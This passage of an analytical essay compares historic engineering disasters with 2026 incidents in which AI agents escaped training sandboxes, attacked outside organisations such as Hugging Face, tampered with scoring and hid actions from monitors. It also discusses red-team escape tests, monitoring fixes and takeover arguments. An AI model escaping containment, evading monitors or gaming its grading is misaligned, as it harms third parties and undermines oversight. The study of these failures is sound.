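The delays differed partly because engineers can rebuild a computer service in a day, while a new hatch or fuselage takes months. The 2026 incidents also killed nobody. The fortyfold difference between NASA's delay and OpenAI's is therefore not a fair measure of how much each cared about safety.

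The difference in who investigated is harder to excuse. NASA's board was hardly independent either, but it could examine the whole spacecraft and all the procedures around it. METR and Redwood studied one part of the failure for a few days, on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, which carried the report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI rather than the researchers for these limits. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents.

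According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators in a fuller inquiry would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

Casar's office pressed Anthropic for answers, a Senate inquiry examined the Hugging Face break-in, and a hearing in Australia covered the government portal. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was also looking into AI developers, but Axios reports that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it should not count as a response. Official questions can bring out documents a company has not volunteered, but they do not by themselves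 give anyone the power to keep a system switched off.

### From stronger walls to better training

Some of the repairs make it harder for an agent to escape. OpenAI now puts risky work behind two separate layers of network protection, so that an agent should still be contained if one fails. Anthropic, which had relied largely on setting up the test environment correctly, added a program that looks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

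Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should normally allow no internet access, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" remains clear even if someone has left a connection open, whereas the model may discover that "You do not have internet access" is false. In July, such a discovery seems to have led Claude to doubt whether anything it saw was real.

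Other repairs concern how staff respond to alerts. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the burden of proof, as SUBSAFE did. But the Navy's programme managers need two other groups to agree before a submarine sails, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can veto its decision to restart.

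The most fundamental fixes are to training, because a better sandbox doesn't make an agent less willing to attack it. OpenAI found that agents had learned some of this behaviour because it worked. In one exercise, an agent meant to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

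Anthropic tested the link between cheating and attacks. It trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other organisations' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than the same model before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

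This experiment is the closest thing in the 2026 response to the mock-up cabin that NASA's investigators burned. It supports the idea that a habit of cheating can grow into a willingness to attack. However, it offered far more chances to cheat than normal. All 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic had flagged a little over a tenth of its usual mix for faults of all kinds. The public models' good behaviour in the simulations does not show that they are safe either, since Claude models had entered three real organisations.

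### How much the race had to do with it

The evidence for haste is clearest at Anthropic. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI likewise says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task has a proper solution. The engineers who built the *Thresher* had been similarly overstretched.

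This shows that both companies were growing faster than their checks, but not that competition was the cause, since a company without rivals can also outgrow its inspectors. The effect of competition is easier to see in what developers are willing to promise. Axios notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models outpaced its ability to control them, and withdrew that commitment in February 2026, before any of these incidents came to light.

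OpenAI describes its repairs as costly and says they delayed its research, but it has given no figures. The delays had a modest effect on its products and evidently left OpenAI able to compete. Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI slowed its release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

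### September and October

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models the same day. In July, OpenAI had taken 12 days to notice that agents were back online and stop them.

Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, using flaws nobody at the company had known about. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance does not cover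 routes that take more effort.

The exercise was nevertheless the sort of test that de Havilland could have run in 1953 but did not. OpenAI looked for the next failure as well as repairing the last one, and it found many problems two months after it began rebuilding its defences.

More problems came to light in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, whereas in August it had mentioned Hugging Face and four other services. The larger number partly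 reflects a more thorough search, and some of the activity may have been minor, but it means the July break-in was not an isolated incident.

### Quick learning or patched symptoms?

One reason to view the response favourably is its speed. Within six weeks of discovering the attack, OpenAI had published a detailed account of its own mistakes, let outsiders examine part of the evidence, and interrupted its most valuable work. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not how long the delay lasts.

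OpenAI also built a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood. A specimen can also pass a test for reasons that do not apply in service, as de Havilland's did when it survived 18,000 pressure cycles. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has added tests for that behaviour, but still finds it difficult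 to identify the most worrying behaviour in advance.

On an unfavourable reading, the companies fixed what had broken and kept racing. Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics left OpenAI around the same time, but this is weak evidence unless we know why they left. The September incident is better evidence, because another agent got online through an ordinary configuration error after two months of work on keeping agents offline.

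Each reading fits a different part of the response. OpenAI became much quicker at noticing trouble and stopping, and it demonstrated this in September by pausing the same day. There is far less evidence that either company has changed what its models will do when they are stuck, the situation in which both sets of incidents began. The full inquiry that METR describes might help show whether either has, but it could take weeks or months, and OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days respectively.

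## What decided whether a disaster led to lasting reform

It is too early to know whether the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic will last. Older disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, allow a longer view. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cause was hot gas leaking past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, 17 years later, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also covers the *Challenger* accident at length. According to the report, the recovery from *Challenger* took 32 months and cost $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle.

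| | Comet, 1954 | USS *Thresher*, 1963 | Apollo 1, 1967 | Soyuz 1, 1967 | *Challenger*, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior warnings** | Cabin fatigue recognised from 1952, but a flawed test reassured the firm | Failed joints on other submarines; 13.8 percent of tested joints rejected | Published warnings and several real fires | Three failed test flights, none of which exposed the parachute fault | Damaged seals on earlier flights; engineers advised a delay the night before |
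| **Pressure from the race** | Commercial, with no sign of knowing haste | Strong | A public deadline with some slack | Strong | A tight schedule but no comparable rival |
| **Surviving evidence** | Most of one aircraft | Crushed wreck, sound recordings, a sister boat to test | The whole cabin | Wreckage on land | Enough to identify the joint |
| **Who investigated** | A state laboratory, then a public court | A Navy court, then Congress | A board mostly from NASA, then Congress | A secret commission, directed by an official who had pressed for the flight | A presidential commission |
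| **Delay** | Four years out of passenger service | A 500-foot depth limit; about five months for missile submarines being built | About 20 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| **Cost** | The firm's lead and most of the market | No reliable total; one recollection of several billion dollars | About $410 million directly, or 1.8 percent of the programme | Unknown | $12 billion |
| **Main reform** | Fatigue tests on a complete, unused cabin | SUBSAFE | Less flammable cabin, new hatch, safety offices | New parachute container | New booster joint, new safety office |
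| **How long it held** | A British rule from 1956; such tests are now normal for airliners | About 20 years, then repaired without another loss | No later fatal cabin fire; safety offices weak by 1986 | Not established | No later booster loss; organisational changes undone by 2003 |

All five programmes eventually repaired the parts they blamed, including the one that investigated in secret. They differed much more in what else they changed and how long those changes lasted.

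### Five conditions, unequally important

An identifiable cause helped less than one might expect. The Navy and NASA reformed without proving one, by correcting every weakness that might have contributed. This works only if the repairs also cover the real cause, and after the Elba crash they did not. A programme therefore needs enough evidence to choose its repairs well, even if it cannot prove a single cause.

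Having a replacement design available mainly affected how long the pause lasted. NASA was already building an improved Apollo spacecraft and flew it in less than two years, while de Havilland needed four to bring back a larger, stronger Comet. The shuttle had no successor, so NASA could replace the booster joint but had to keep flying a vehicle whose design the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called inherently vulnerable, a result of compromises made to get it approved in 1972.

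An organization's funding determined whether it could afford delays after a disaster. Congress paid for the Navy's and NASA's delays, while de Havilland had only the income from its customers.

The rival's own troubles also mattered, and a programme can't plan for those. NASA's long pause after the Apollo fire seems to have done little harm to its chances in the race, partly because Vladimir Komarov's death grounded Soviet crews for 18 months of that time. The US Navy's rival, the Soviet Navy, was also losing submarines, but de Havilland's competitors had no such setback. In none of these cases did a competitor stop for a year or more while its rival kept going without a major setback, and still win. But a reform can last even after the company that made it loses its lead, as the reforms that followed the Comet crashes did.

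The remaining condition is an investigator with authority over the programme. The table suggests that what matters most is who holds that authority after the investigation ends. The presidential commission on *Challenger* was more independent than the Navy's court of inquiry, but NASA undid many of the changes the commission had prompted. The Navy largely investigated itself, yet it ended up with a safety office that can keep a submarine in port.

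The table has only five cases, so other explanations would fit it too. NASA provides better evidence because its own records and those of outside reviewers show when particular safeguards weakened.

### From Apollo to *Challenger* to *Columbia*

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the safety offices that NASA set up after the Apollo fire got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Budget cuts before 1986 also reduced the offices' staff. The shuttle's programme manager later listed five failures of communication or organisation that affected the decision to launch *Challenger*. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced four of them to faults in the safety programme.

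The commission wanted a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and no dependence on the programmes. NASA created an office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at the centres still relied on the programmes for money. What followed was a long series of reviews:

- In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited spending for Congress, reported that NASA had no independent and effective safety organisation. NASA did not change how it funded safety.
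- In 1996 NASA began transferring much of the shuttle's safety work to a contractor and cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. The advisory panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire found no unacceptable risk in the new contract.
- In 1999, after several close calls, an independent team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk.
- In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

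Three of these four reviews identified the problem, but none of the reviewers could stop a launch.

*Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat protection on the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Engineers had gradually come to treat foam loss as normal, as they had with damaged O-rings before *Challenger*. After a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers set a deadline for correcting the problem, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

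Both times, NASA also wrongly put the burden of proof on the engineers who raised concerns. In 1986 engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to prove that the cold would be dangerous. In 2003 engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing in orbit, and managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures.

Some of the reforms may have made the danger harder to see. After *Challenger*, NASA began separating familiar faults from unfamiliar ones so the unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and it classed the foam as familiar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also thought the number of changes NASA had made since 1986 encouraged people to believe the system was safe.

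The board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind *Challenger* "have not been fixed". Inadequate concern about unexpected faults, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned. This conclusion is not fully independent of earlier work. According to *NASA Cultures* (2006), the chapter comparing the two accidents was largely written by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had already explained *Challenger* by the gradual acceptance of faults. But the evidence that safeguards had weakened does not depend on her theory. AIP's *Science Committee Begins Shuttle Accident Hearings* (2003) reports that NASA had granted 3,200 waivers for the shuttle and had not reviewed 1,000 of them in ten years.

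### Schedule pressure without a rival

By 2003 the shuttle programme was under pressure to meet a deadline, although it had no competitor comparable to the Soviet Moon programme. Managers wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, in February 2004, and staff were working evenings and weekends to meet that date. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board that investigated the Columbia accident, told Congress that many workers felt "enormous schedule pressure" while managers said they did not. According to AIP, he also said that this pressure had not caused the accident. But his board's report lists schedule pressure among the accident's organisational roots, so he may have meant only that it was not the direct cause.

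According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the end of the Cold War race added to the pressure on NASA, which lost its best argument for more money but kept its ambitions. The shuttle's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA cut safety staff to save money. A race encourages managers to hurry, but it also gives legislators a reason to pay for repairs, as Congress did after the Apollo fire. Ending the race between AI developers would therefore remove one reason to hurry, but the winner might not keep spending on safety.

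### The Navy as a model

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. It was most interested in how the two Navy programmes separate technical authority from the management of cost and schedule, and it wanted NASA to have an equally independent technical authority.

The board's evidence that these models work was suggestive at best. Rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, but differences between the rockets could explain part of the gap. The board also said SUBSAFE had proved its value, but the Navy's record of submarine losses is not enough to establish that.

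Its evidence about how organizations remember accidents was more telling. From 1996, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a NASA team examined SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, between July and December 2002 and finished an interim report on 20 December, six weeks before the *Columbia* accident. NASA was therefore looking for a remedy without a new disaster to prompt it, but it had not yet adopted one.

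After the accident, people in Washington expected the reforms to come under pressure quickly. At a hearing in September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Committee on Science, said he was concerned that NASA might already be rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). The following month, Gehman expected cost and schedule pressures to be back in 12 to 18 months. According to SpaceNews, he wanted a process for raising safety problems that did not depend on senior managers stepping in. NASA hired a firm called BST to help change its safety culture across the agency, and gave it 30 days to assess the situation and write a plan.

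Paul Sullivan, who described SUBSAFE to Congress in 2003, later offered an explanation of why such reforms fade. In his view, a safety culture usually begins with a tragedy, but after a couple of generations of new managers, the people in charge have not lived through it. They become complacent, and another tragedy follows (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan packs house at Carderock for lecture on submarine safety*).

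NASA's history roughly fits this pattern. *Challenger* came 19 years after the Apollo fire, and *Columbia* 17 years after that. In June 2024, 21 years after *Columbia*, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. The crew recovered four and docked safely, but NASA brought the spacecraft home empty. A few selected intervals are weak evidence, though, and an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, only three years after the fire.

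The Starliner investigation is mainly evidence that the same weaknesses can return. According to Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that decision-making and leadership had failed more seriously than the hardware, and that NASA's hands-off management had left it without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence. In 2003, the Columbia board criticised a similar retreat from close inspection. Wattles (2026) adds in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA at first let the programme responsible for Starliner investigate itself.

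Nobody died on Starliner, but NASA put the flight in the same formal category as *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The category is broad and includes any accident causing more than $2 million of damage. Because of the near miss, astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, after further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

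### The cases missing from the table

Famous reforms come from programmes that survived their disasters and kept records, so they are a poor sample of what happens in technology races.

Suppose 100 programmes are competing in a technology race. Half invest heavily in safety from the start, and half neglect it. If 10 percent of the careful programmes and 50 percent of the careless ones have a disaster, there will be 30 disasters, 5 in careful programmes and 25 in careless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that five out of six of those programmes had neglected safety, although only half of all programmes did.

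Suppose 10 of the careless programmes collapse after their disasters and leave few records. A historian would then see only the other 20, all of which recovered and could reform. Every disaster would appear survivable, even though one in three ended the programme.

Both distortions probably affect the real record, though nobody knows by how much. A history built around disasters would mostly leave out Naval Reactors, and passenger airships never had a reformed second generation. The record may also be missing reforms that the Soviet Navy kept secret.

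A fairer sample would start with races instead of accidents. Researchers might take every company that tried to build a jet airliner in the decade after the Second World War, or every country that built nuclear submarines, and choose the list before looking at what happened to them. For each programme they would need:

- dated records of safety spending, tests and design changes, beginning before any accident
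- near misses as well as disasters, with the hours flown or sailed, so that they could calculate rates
- the reasons why abandoned programmes ended
- at least 20 years of follow-up, because a reform can look permanent for that long

Researchers would need to compare safety work after a disaster with safety work over the same years in similar programmes that had no disaster. Engineering standards often rise over time anyway, so without this comparison researchers would credit the disaster with improvements that were already coming.

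Near misses would be especially informative because they could show whether people reform when nobody has died. But it is easy to learn too little from them. In the lecture McKnight described, Sullivan pointed out that an accident usually involves a chain of failures. If investigators fix only the fault that nearly killed everyone, the other four or five remain.

Even a sample this careful could not include human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

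## If the first serious AI failure cannot be recovered from

The case for expecting an unrecoverable failure from AI rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he calls survivable disasters "endurable" and unrecoverable ones "terminal". An existential risk, in his terms, is the risk of a terminal disaster for all of humanity. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by trial and error, but only because each left survivors.

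Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to alignment. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The argument in six steps

The three writers emphasise different parts of the argument, which together run as follows.

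1. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control permanently. Bostrom imagined a system that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine and kills the person who asked.
2. People can learn from a mistake only if someone survives to correct it. Bostrom therefore calls it "unworkable" to wait and see what happens when the danger is existential.
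3. Some system will be the first one able to cause such a disaster. Yudkowsky calls running it the first critical try, because if it goes wrong nobody gets another.
4. Developers cannot find out whether their methods work on that system by letting it fail. They have to test on weaker systems and trust that the results carry over. But a weak system never has a realistic chance to overpower its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one.
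5. Clear but survivable disasters will come from weaker systems. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop.
6. Developers cannot put off the critical try forever, because competitors will reach the same level of capability within a few years.

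On this argument, developers need working methods before they run the first such system, and cannot rely on learning them from a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks people would probably work out alignment within a century if they could retry after every fatal mistake, so he is not claiming that it is impossible.

If the first try could be fatal, some of the safety work has to come before it. The stronger conclusion, that smaller, earlier failures will teach people little, depends on the claims about weaker systems, and those claims are much more open to dispute.

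In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help people deal with other dangers. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence only fourth among the likely causes of sudden extinction, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. But he also explained why competitors would neglect such risks. Reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, so markets will probably provide too little protection.

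### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that AI systems could irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects Yudkowsky's inference that developers cannot learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures, work on open theoretical questions, and set standards that nobody can yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI system.

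Christiano therefore thinks the lack of a second chance makes the scientific problem only modestly harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. A company can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve alignment in time. De Havilland could not keep selling an airliner that broke up in the air, but a misaligned AI system might serve its customers well for years.

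Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems provide useful information, but he and Christiano disagree about how much of it will apply to stronger ones. Christiano gives several reasons for optimism. He argues that developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually grow, so they do not have to train a weak system and then trust it after a sudden leap in intelligence. Training also rewards impressive work, so a system that hid its abilities would tend to lose out to one that showed them. Researchers can also study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can study later problems by observing systems that are not trying to fool them, and if they fail, those later problems hardly matter.

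These are good reasons to expect some learning, but they provide less assurance about a system's aims than about its abilities. A system could do excellent work throughout training and still conceal what it would do with more power. Steady and predictable progress could also be followed by a jump to superintelligence. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that this depends largely on whether developers can stop at a system that does research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. Stopping there would be especially hard in a race, because such a system could also help a developer pull ahead.

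Christiano is optimistic about the science, but not about waiting for a disaster. He warns that there may never be a clear alarm, and that the time between weak and very strong AI could be short.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that a single AI system will be decisive. Their 2025 essay compares AI to electricity and the internet. According to Aalborg University, which set the essay as course reading, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their approach to safety as similar to cybersecurity, where engineers keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses without expecting a final solution. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that worries about alignment assume AI systems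 will act on their own where the stakes are high, but that people do not use safety-critical systems this way.

If they are right, AI failures will mostly be survivable, and the history of aircraft and submarines is a reasonable guide. Their critics doubt that change will stay gradual. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make it a normal technology.

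The agent break-ins of 2026 fit parts of both views. The developers contained the agents and fixed the weaknesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents were still in training or testing when they attacked outside organisations, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They prefer to make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with them, quotes their three objections to extraordinary intervention: it tends to restrict activity over anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government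 processes.

The first objection conflicts with the no-second-chance argument, because a government that always waited for demonstrated harm before regulating would have no defence against an unrecoverable failure. But Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to distrust anticipated harms. Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, and thought states should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that developed it without adequate controls. More than 20 years later, nobody has built the self-replicating machines he feared. A forecast of extinction can seem to justify almost anything, so the evidence for it needs careful checking before anyone acts.

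### A model with invented numbers

Suppose each new generation of AI models has a 5 percent chance of causing a survivable disaster, a 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable one, and a 94 percent chance of causing neither. When the first disaster comes, the chance that it is survivable is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.01}=\frac{5}{6}$$

Under these assumptions, the first serious AI failure would probably be survivable, like the Chernobyl-scale disaster that one person told Stuart Russell was the best case. The chance that it would be unrecoverable is one in six.

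Now suppose developers build 20 generations. Without reform, humanity has to survive a 1 percent risk 20 times, so the chance of an unrecoverable failure at some point is

$$1-0.99^{20}=18.2\%$$

If developers cut that risk tenfold before the first generation, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance falls to

$$1-0.999^{20}=2.0\%$$

The calculation is longer if developers make the same tenfold cut only after the first survivable disaster. There are two ways to avoid an unrecoverable failure. Either all 20 generations pass quietly, or the first disaster is a survivable one, in some generation $k$, and the later, safer generations do not cause an unrecoverable one. Adding the chances gives

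$$0.94^{20}+\sum_{k=1}^{20}0.94^{k-1}\times0.05\times0.999^{20-k}=0.290+0.585=0.875$$

In each term of the sum, $k-1$ quiet generations come before the disaster and $20-k$ safer ones come after it. The chance of an unrecoverable failure is therefore 12.5 percent. Reform after a disaster reduces the chance by only about a third as much as the same reform would have at the start.

This is because 11.8 of the 12.5 percentage points come from unrecoverable failures that happen before any survivable one. Only 0.7 points come from failures after the reform, so even a reform that removed all later danger would leave the 11.8 percent unchanged.

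The comparison may be unfair to waiting, because engineers learn from a disaster what to fix, and measures taken without that knowledge may work less well. But early measures do not have to be nearly as effective. Halving the danger from the start would lower the chance of an unrecoverable failure to 9.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for a tenfold cut after a disaster. Removing about a third of the danger from the start would be enough to match the later cut.

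The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the chance of an unrecoverable failure within 20 generations.

| Assumption | No reform | Reform after the first survivable disaster | Same reform from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 18.2% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Survivable disasters are more common, at 20% per generation | 18.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Survivable disasters are rarer, at 1% per generation | 18.2% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
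| No unrecoverable danger in the first 10 generations, then 2% in each | 18.3% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| The reform has an even chance of missing the real cause | 18.2% | 15.4% | 10.1% |
| The reform certainly misses the real cause | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Waiting to reform looks best when survivable disasters are frequent, or when they have time to happen before systems become powerful enough to cause an unrecoverable one. Even then, the risk is at least three times as high as with the same reform from the start.

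Reform could realistically target the wrong cause, as it did after the Elba crash, when modifications to the Comet left its cabin as weak as before. In the row with an even chance of a mistake, developers get one attempt at reform. If every later survivable disaster gives them another attempt, the chance of an unrecoverable disaster falls only from 15.4 to 14.9 percent, because the danger continues while they wait. A survivable disaster could also make the race more reckless. If the first one doubled the unrecoverable danger from then on, the chance would rise to 23.8 percent, higher than with no reaction at all.

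These percentages are not estimates of the real danger. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI could cause an unrecoverable failure should divide every figure in the table by ten. Acting early would still be better than waiting by the same ratio, but it would prevent less harm, so expensive precautions would be harder to justify. The model also leaves out the cost of safety work and assumes that the generations are independent. If every generation shared one hidden flaw, a single failure could reveal much more than it does in the model, or a single mistaken repair could leave them all exposed.

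### Would smaller failures come first?

For some natural dangers, small examples help people estimate large ones. Bostrom notes that scientists can study small meteor impacts to judge how likely a species-destroying one is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI does not work like this, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think a system may do nothing clearly alarming while it is still weak enough to be safe.

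Christiano expects a smoother progression. He thinks that before any system can easily overpower humanity with some exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will already have transformed research or found more ordinary ways to kill people. Developers would therefore deal with dangerous AI well before they faced the most extreme version.

Whether survivable failures come first may depend on the kind of failure. Cheating on a task can benefit a system at any level of ability, so weak systems will do it often and developers will see it grow more serious, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Trying to seize control benefits a system only if it succeeds. A power-seeking system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so developers might not see a series of increasingly large attempts. Survivable failures are therefore likely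 to come first, but they may mostly be cases of cheating.

People also have to recognise a warning when they get one. Writing in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares list several that had already occurred. Models had pretended to be aligned, tried to blackmail their operators and attempted to escape from laboratory systems. These incidents were easy to discount because they were rare, happened in contrived tests and might have been role-play. Each new one also seemed less surprising than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares call the world's reaction a "collective shrug". That description no longer fits the developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work in 2026, but it is a fair warning about how quickly people get used to such news.

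They also worry that developers cannot understand a failure well enough to learn from it. After the Apollo 1 fire, they think, NASA could work out exactly what had gone wrong because its engineers understood every component. They argue that AI developers, by contrast, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what produced it.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA made its spacecraft safer without ever proving what had started the fire. AI developers can similarly strengthen the barriers around a system without fully understanding its aims. But unlike a spark, a capable AI system may look for ways around those barriers. NASA could also check its repairs by burning a full-size copy of the cabin, whereas nobody can safely check an AI system's barriers by letting a superintelligence try to escape.

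### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Even a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. Encouragingly, the nuclear industry reformed after an accident that killed nobody at the time. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

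President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, and the government regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sets standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, so that companies that run plants badly are embarrassed in front of their peers.

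This was self-regulation, but electricity companies had a strong reason to take it seriously. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against them all, and most of them served different regions, so they were not competing for customers. AI companies would also suffer from a disaster at a competitor, but they compete for the same customers. They may be less willing to let inspectors compare their weaknesses or to slow down when a rival does not.

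The Three Mile Island accident led to no binding treaty. Other countries studied it and improved their training, but the harm had stayed inside the United States. Chernobyl was different because its fallout crossed borders. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it for an explanation. Soviet officials gave a full account that August at a meeting with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations.

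Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had agreed on two binding conventions. One requires a country to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others, and the other makes it easier to send help. Negotiations on this scale normally take years, but the IAEA sped these up because the Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts, and its staff knew how to draft a treaty. Reactor operators also formed a world association modelled on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island.

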